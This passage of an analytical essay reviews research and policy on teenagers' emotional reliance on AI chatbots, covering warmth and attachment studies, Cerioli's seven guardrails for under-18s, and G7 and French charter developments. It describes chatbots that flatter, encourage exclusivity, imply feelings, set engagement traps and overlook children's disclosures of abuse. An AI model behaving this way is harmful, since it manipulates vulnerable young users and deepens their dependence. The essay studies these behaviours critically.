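To check that the measure matched what people perceive, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini, one prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first version averaged 4 and the second 3.25, so different instructions were enough to change how human the same model seemed. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply. A rater who saw only one answer to the jealous-friend prompt could therefore miss much of what a longer conversation would show.

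Kim and colleagues come closest to Cerioli's own subject because they studied young people. They recruited 284 American parent–child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, to read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In the relational version the chatbot expressed care and promised to be there. In the transparent version it was supportive but pointed out that AI has no feelings. The children rated both on five-point scales:

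| Children's rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Of the children who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. Parents were more cautious, but 53.4% also chose the relational style for their child.

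Kim and colleagues treat the two styles as similarly helpful because the difference in helpfulness ratings was not statistically significant. But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant, so the study is weak evidence that a plainer chatbot is just as useful.

Children who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. The differences were moderate. On a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the relational group scored 51.3 for anxiety, which is close to average, and the transparent group scored 44.9. Only about 35 children preferred the transparent style, and the study cannot show whether distress causes the preference. Cerioli presents the three studies as independent support for her premises, but Pilyoung Kim was also one of her expert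 advisers and spoke at the Lab.

Attachment takes longer to form than the few minutes needed to read a transcript. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, a mathematical adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned participants to the versions.

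Compared with the colder models, the warmer ones increased participants' sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale and their feeling of being understood by 10. The warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the start of the month but only 4 points more at the end, while sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the AI more while liking it less. Users of the warmer models moved towards seeing the AI as a companion but on average still saw it as more of a tool, though Cerioli writes that they came to see it as a companion rather than a tool.

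Attachment peaked with the moderately warm model and was lower with the warmest, which people found less appealing. This is a problem for any scale on which a higher score always means more risk. Declarations of love might put a teenager off, while pleasant, attentive replies might keep them coming back. The median model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the peak.

None of the three studies measured development. Ibrahim and colleagues measured perception in adults, and Kim and colleagues measured children's impressions of a chatbot they had never used. Kirk and colleagues measured emotional and social health and found no discernible effect, good or bad, from the warmer models after a month. Adults who have already learned to handle a quarrel may react differently from teenagers who are still learning. Whether a warm chatbot leaves a 14-year-old less able to make up with a friend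 remains untested.

### Warmth for isolated teenagers

A warm manner might do the most good for the teenagers Cerioli worries about. A boy with nobody to confide in may tell a friendly chatbot something he would not tell a plain one, and the chatbot could then help him approach an adult. Kim and colleagues found that parents who chose the relational style often had lonely or socially anxious children in mind. AIBM (2025), a research institute concerned with boys and men, called the evidence on AI companions weak, the potential benefits significant and the risks high. It recommended precaution and rapid evaluation.

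Chatbots can both comfort and harm the same teenagers. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* summarises research on teenagers' posts about overreliance. About a quarter of the posts suggested that the writer used the companion service Character.AI for emotional or psychological support. Some writers also described lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships. The writers were already worried about their use, so the posts cannot show how common either experience is.

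Cerioli accepts part of the objection. She sees real opportunities for anxious and isolated teenagers, and the Lab left open how much empathy a chatbot should express. Under her approach, a designer can still keep "that sounds hard" while removing the chatbot's made-up childhood. Kirk and colleagues found that people disclosed slightly more to warmer models, but none of these studies tested whether disclosure led to a conversation with a parent or counsellor. Until someone tests this, the case for removing false claims and exclusivity is stronger than the case for making every reply neutral.

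### What the child has said

Rating a chatbot's replies can also miss what is happening to the child. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) gives the example of a girl who asks for help with a homework project on volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. A chatbot could answer the volcano question in a neutral tone and ignore the injury.

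Egal and Taskin examined 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. Of the 144 categories they could classify, 104 concerned the model's output and 25 the user's intent. None covered a child's disclosure of harm by someone else. They then sent five invented disclosures to each of six consumer chatbots in August 2026, and none of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that child interviewers recommend.

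They do not mention Cerioli or assess her taxonomy. The gap they describe still matters for her method, because a reply can be bad even if its cues are low-intensity. Her guardrails partly cover this by requiring a clear route to human help after a child discloses self-harm or something similar. That would work only if the system recognised the disclosure, which children often make indirectly. Many harmless complaints also sound like disclosures, and alerting a parent is dangerous if the parent is responsible for the harm.

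Researchers can also look for reliance in what users write. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) codes signs such as seeking comfort from the AI itself or letting it decide whether an emotional reaction is justified. Two teenagers could receive the same moderately warm reply, and only one might show these signs. Rating both sides of a conversation would help researchers distinguish a chatbot that invites reliance from a user who already relies on it.

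### The Emotional Reliance framework

Cerioli and her colleagues promised in the March 2026 report that the next publication would contain full definitions of the cues, a set of standard scenarios and a method for calibrating expert ratings. They do not appear to have published it. The March report was still the newest entry on the Paris Peace Forum's publications page in May, and the research that iRAISE presented in June was the mapping of effects by age.

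There also appear to be no results from real products. At the Lab, participants played a chatbot and wrote its replies themselves, and Cerioli acknowledges that the intensity levels may not match those of systems teenagers use. She describes the Lab's results as a prototype and plans to analyse replies from actual products.

Other groups have already tested commercial models on related questions. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from KORA, a benchmark covering 25 categories of risk. On average, models failed nearly half of the scenarios. KORA tests safety more broadly, so it cannot replace ratings of emotional pull. Ibrahim and colleagues' tool is closer to Cerioli's purpose. It is publicly available and allows longer conversations and different simulated users. A researcher could use it to discuss the jealous-friend problem with current chatbots for twenty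 turns and check whether they ever mention a trusted adult.

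## Limits for under-18s and the effort to make them standards

Cerioli recommended limits before a rating method was finished. By the end of the iRAISE Lab, participants had agreed on seven things a chatbot should not do with anyone under 18, and she calls these limits non-negotiable. She argues that, in general, these behaviours could do serious harm, while their benefits are small or available in some safer way. For example, a chatbot can comfort a lonely teenager without pretending to be in love with them.

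### The seven guardrails

1. No sexual or romantic framing, including role-played relationships. Simulated intimacy can look like real affection, and a teenager may have little experience to compare it with.
2. No encouragement of over-reliance or exclusivity. A line such as "only I understand you" gives a teenager a reason to stop confiding in people who could help.
3. No ambiguity about being non-human. Hints of real feelings make it easier for a teenager to forget that nobody is there.
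4. No systematic over-agreeableness. Constant approval takes the place of the disagreement that teenagers learn from.
5. Cautious defaults when context is thin. If a user asks how to lose five kilos by Friday, the chatbot cannot see whether the user has an eating disorder.
6. Firm handling of self-harm and similar disclosures. The chatbot should follow a set procedure that leads to human help, because a long heart-to-heart could deepen reliance on a system that can't check whether the teenager is safe.
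7. No engagement traps, meaning words or features that discourage a teenager from leaving. Cerioli argues that companies should not treat time spent as a sign of value when the user is a child.

Some of these limits are much easier to check than others. A tester can search transcripts for flirting, but showing that a chatbot is systematically over-agreeable requires many conversations and a decision about how much agreement is too much.

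Fiction is a hard case for the rule on ambiguity. Suppose a story app for 13-year-olds lets the reader question a shipwrecked captain, who complains that his leg aches in the cold. Read literally, the rule forbids this because the captain implies that he has a body and a mind. But a girl who is enjoying the story is no more deceived than she would be by *Treasure Island*. A sensible version of the rule would allow the captain's complaint but require the app to drop the character if she sincerely asks whether someone is there. It would also stop him from telling her that he missed her while she was at school, because that remark is about her life, not the story.

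The rule on over-reliance is harder to apply to a general chatbot. A 15-year-old boy who uses one for chemistry homework might type one night that his friends have dropped him and that the chatbot is the only one he can talk to. He has offered exclusivity without the chatbot encouraging it. Thanking him for his trust would accept that role, but sending him straight to a counsellor might end the only conversation he is willing to have. The best reply is probably to discuss the problem for a few turns and then ask who else he could tell. But a tester who saw only that exchange could not know whether he then turned to other people or began confiding in the chatbot every night. To enforce the rule, someone would have to look at weeks of conversation, which raises a privacy problem.

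### Five open questions

Participants at the Lab did not settle whether standards should cover that boy's chatbot at all. It was one of five questions they left for further research:

- how much empathy a chatbot should express, and when warmth helps a teenager seek help instead of making them dependent
- whether a chatbot may use phrases such as "I want to help", which imply that it has intentions
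- whether characters in fiction may claim physical sensations, given that vulnerable teenagers may find the boundary harder to see
- whether standards should apply only to products for teenagers or also to general chatbots, and whether companions and interactive characters should meet the same standards
- how protection should change with age, and what to call this, since "age-appropriate" has political and legal implications

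The scope of the limits matters most, because teenagers mainly use general-purpose chatbots. Cerioli's focus on behaviour suggests that the limits should cover these chatbots too. A company's terms of service don't settle the scope. Gioino (2026), in *Doctors and education experts who studied AI’s impact on the young*, reports campaigners' complaint that Anthropic bars under-18s from its own service while MagicSchool AI, a widely used school platform, runs on its models.

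Wording that implies an AI has intentions looks like the easiest issue to resolve. A company could replace "I want to help" with "here are two options" at little cost, even without proof that the change matters. Adjusting answers to a child's age is harder. Even the oldest of Cerioli's four age bands groups 13-year-olds with 17-year-olds, and a frank answer about contraception might suit one better than the other.

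### From Paris to New Delhi

In October 2025, eight months after the coalition's launch, Cerioli moderated a panel at the Paris Peace Forum's annual meeting. The speakers were:

- Lauren Jonas of OpenAI
- Chloé Setter of Google
- Cécile Aptel of UNICEF
- Irakli Beridze of UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute
- Michael Preston of the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, which studies children's media
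- Laurence Devillers of Sorbonne University
- Clara Chappaz, for the French government

A separate roundtable discussed what children should be able to expect from AI. According to Neugnot-Cerioli, participants in these discussions wanted clear standards without waiting for long-term studies. They also warned that Western assumptions about adolescence may not hold elsewhere. France's is the only government she lists as taking part, and she concedes that this is too narrow to claim global coverage.

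The Forum and everyone.AI released her report on adolescents in New Delhi in February 2026, at a side event of the India AI Impact Summit. Cerioli spoke there with Seret, Adrien Abécassis of the Forum and four others, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Recap of our Side Events at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In a separate Franco-Indian session, the French AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, invited scientists worldwide to contribute to France's G7 work on AI and children. The Paris Peace Forum's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists Abécassis in that session, where he called for measures that outsiders could audit, but does not list Cerioli.

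### The G7 and the June meetings

Cerioli and Hipp mapped AI's effects by age in response to the minister's call. everyone.AI hosted the mapping's official launch online in May. The invitation, *Shaping GenAI’s Impact on Child Development*, advertises a panel from industry and government but does not list the panellists.

On 15 June the Forum, everyone.AI and the Human Technology Foundation presented the mapping again at the Paris offices of the consultancy BCG and launched a manifesto by 95 young people. The manifesto partly answers Cerioli's complaint that adults consult young people too late, although writing one is not the same as having a say in the test method. The event had the label of France's G7 presidency, and Apple, Google and Orange were due to send representatives, according to the Paris Peace Forum. Cerioli contributed the research, and the event page, *G7, AI and Children*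 (2026), lists Seret as the panel's moderator.

According to Digital Watch, the G7's digital ministers had by then agreed on principles covering harmful content, exploitation and the use of AI chatbots, in which they ask companies to build safety into their services. Cerioli was asking for something similar, but so were many child-safety groups, so the overlap does not show that her work influenced the ministers.

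That month she also joined Chappaz and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, on the OpenAI panel. OpenAI posted the recording on 26 June, but the speakers referred to the G7 leaders' summit in Evian as still to come. Cerioli said that emotional reliance had been "really foreseeable". She recalled that two and a half years earlier, experts had no good evidence about children and AI but knew enough about attachment and the adolescent brain to expect the problem. Her 2024 report gives this some support because it listed attachment to conversational agents among its many concerns, though one good prediction doesn't make the others reliable.

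Cerioli gave the example of a teenager who tells a chatbot that it is like a best friend. The chatbot replies that it is an AI and cannot experience friendship quite as humans do, then adds that it truly enjoys their conversations and will always be there. The disclaimer is correct, but the reassurance that follows undermines it. Cerioli said that such disclaimers "will remain anecdotal" if the system goes on to behave like a friend.

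Lehane spoke next and listed five baselines for young users:

- age checks, with a version for 13- to 18-year-olds as the default when OpenAI is unsure of a user's age
- tools for parents
- no targeted advertising
- regular reminders that the user is talking to AI
- ways to escalate worrying conversations to families, experts or the police

The five-point list includes reminders and escalation, which overlap with Cerioli's guardrails on non-human status and self-harm. It does not cover flattery, exclusivity or engagement traps, which depend on how the chatbot talks. Lehane called the five points a baseline and said OpenAI would have to build on them.

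OpenAI had also proposed an international institute on youth AI safety to governments in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), published on 2 June. The company said that responsibility should not fall mainly on parents or young people. Lehane argued that existing AI safety institutes concentrate on catastrophic risks. The proposed institute could run the kind of tests Cerioli wants, provided companies did not choose what it tested.

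### The November charter

Governments instead put the next stage of the work under a separate coalition on children's rights and AI, which began in July. France, Spain and Kenya chaired its launch, and its members included 18 states and several UN agencies, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). Technology companies also belong to it, according to UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026).

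The Paris Peace Forum had promised that iRAISE's work would feed into its November 2026 meeting, which included a summit on childhood and produced two separate texts. The Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026) is a broad statement on children's rights, covering hunger, disease and displacement as well as digital environments. The Élysée, the French president's office, published the text on AI, the *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), which combines common principles with a programme of independent research.

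President Emmanuel Macron took part. Participants committed to ensuring that AI tools intended for children are tested and evaluated before release, according to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of countries signed a declaration. Testing before release is close to what Cerioli and Muss Laurenty recommended in 2024, though Chappaz had also asked for it in June. The phrase "intended for children" again leaves the scope unclear, since a general chatbot that a 15-year-old uses in private may not count.

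On 12 November, OpenAI announced in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* that it had signed the charter and pledged $2 million to the new coalition's research network. The money is for tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. Anthropic was also due to sign, according to Loupia's *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (2026), published on the morning of the summit. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Cerioli nor everyone.AI and does not commit the company to her seven guardrails. It is unclear whether she had a part in the November meeting or the charter.

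### Can work that began with companies' questions hold them to account?

Cerioli began her report on adolescents with what AI companies wanted to know. She explains that this tied the work to decisions product teams were already making, instead of a list of hypothetical risks, and gave priority to the people able to change the products. There is a good case for this, because engineers have to turn a developmental psychologist's advice that teenagers need friction into a decision about what the chatbot replies when a user says their sister is being unfair.

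Cerioli writes that emotional reliance has commercial value, and she wants companies to avoid business models that depend on it. A company that followed the guardrails and removed flattery and engagement traps might well see less use of its products.

The starting point probably had more effect on what Cerioli left out. Product teams are more likely to ask how a chatbot should behave with a 14-year-old than whether a 14-year-old should have it. They did ask about limits on time and number of turns, which could directly reduce use, but Cerioli says her approach cannot fully answer those questions. She suggests that reducing a chatbot's emotional pull would make such limits less necessary, which may be true but is also the answer a company would prefer.

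In *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, a joint statement published by the children's rights organisation CRIN, NGOs argued that commercial interests too often come before children's, and named features that encourage prolonged use or emotional dependency. Cerioli shares this concern, but she has chosen to work with AI companies.

Cerioli hasn't yet used her method to publish results for named products, which is necessary to hold companies to account. On OpenAI's own panel, she described the best-friend reply but said, "I don't even know which model it was anymore," and added that the models all do much the same thing. If so, comparing them by name would be especially useful.

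The other concern is funding, because her report on adolescents contains no funding statement and readers cannot tell whether any company that supplied questions also helped fund the report. Since everyone.AI also advises companies, it would be more credible when it judges their products if it published its donors and any fees it receives. On the OpenAI panel, Chappaz said she wanted companies to support researchers in this field. The November charter offers a model for doing so. According to OpenAI, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and their findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive.

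### Redesign or restrict

Cerioli believes that adolescents "should benefit from GenAI systems and should be able to access them", but objects that most of these systems are adult products which teenagers happen to use. She has stressed the risks more when speaking to parents. According to the notes for *Brains, Bias, and Bedtime*, an interview on the podcast Women talkin' 'bout AI, she discussed why learning should be hard and why some educational technology does more harm than good. On another podcast, Scrolling 2 Death, she discussed AI's addictive nature and the importance of face-to-face contact, and called for developers to work with experts on children.

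In April 2026, a coalition of more than 250 experts and organisations, led by the American child-advocacy nonprofit Fairplay, called for a much stricter limit, a five-year moratorium on all generative AI products that students use in American and Canadian schools, from pre-kindergarten to twelfth grade. Gioino reports that the pause would allow time for independent audits, a vetting process and a public register of the tools schools use. The coalition wants a permanent ban on any product that fails.

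Emily Cherkin, who co-wrote the proposal, compared AI in classrooms to a hospital offering children an untested drug and asking parents to trust it. She also argued that children who never build a skill have nothing to hand over to a machine. Cerioli makes a similar argument about displacement but draws a different conclusion.

Some of the experiments in the Stanford review found gains, so the moratorium's supporters go too far when they say that generative AI has no proven educational benefit. They are right, though, that benefits are inconsistent and long-term effects unknown. They also have a good reason to focus on schools, because a teenager can't easily refuse an app that a teacher assigns. But a school ban would do little about the emotional reliance that worries Cerioli most, since pupils could still confide in chatbots outside school. It would also block supervised classroom uses,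 such as a maths tutor.

The two approaches overlap in practice. Cerioli's first guardrail is itself a restriction, since it would close romantic companion apps to everyone under 18. Loupia reports that Macron has similarly said that if some uses of AI put children at risk, they must be banned.

Existing laws mostly regulate how chatbots behave. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines by capabilities such as sustaining a relationship. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. They also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These rules cover parts of three guardrails, but a chatbot could issue every reminder and still promise to always be there.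 The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, which would be hard to prove against a chatbot that is merely too agreeable.

The sharper disagreement is over who must prove that AI is safe for children, and what they must show. In *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*, the 5Rights Foundation, a founding participant in Cerioli's coalition, calls for AI to reach children only when it is "demonstrated to be safe and rights-respecting". If safe means harmless to development over many years, no current chatbot could pass, and the rule would amount to a long ban. If it means that a chatbot doesn't flirt, claim to be human or beg a child to stay, a company could test for that before release. The second standard is achievable now and would give the guardrails some force while researchers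 carry out the longer studies.

Either approach depends on knowing how old the user is. Chappaz told the OpenAI panel that French children open their first social media account at eight on average, although the platforms' minimum age is 13. OpenAI's default for users whose age it can't confirm would help a 15-year-old, but it would give an eight-year-old a chatbot designed for teenagers.
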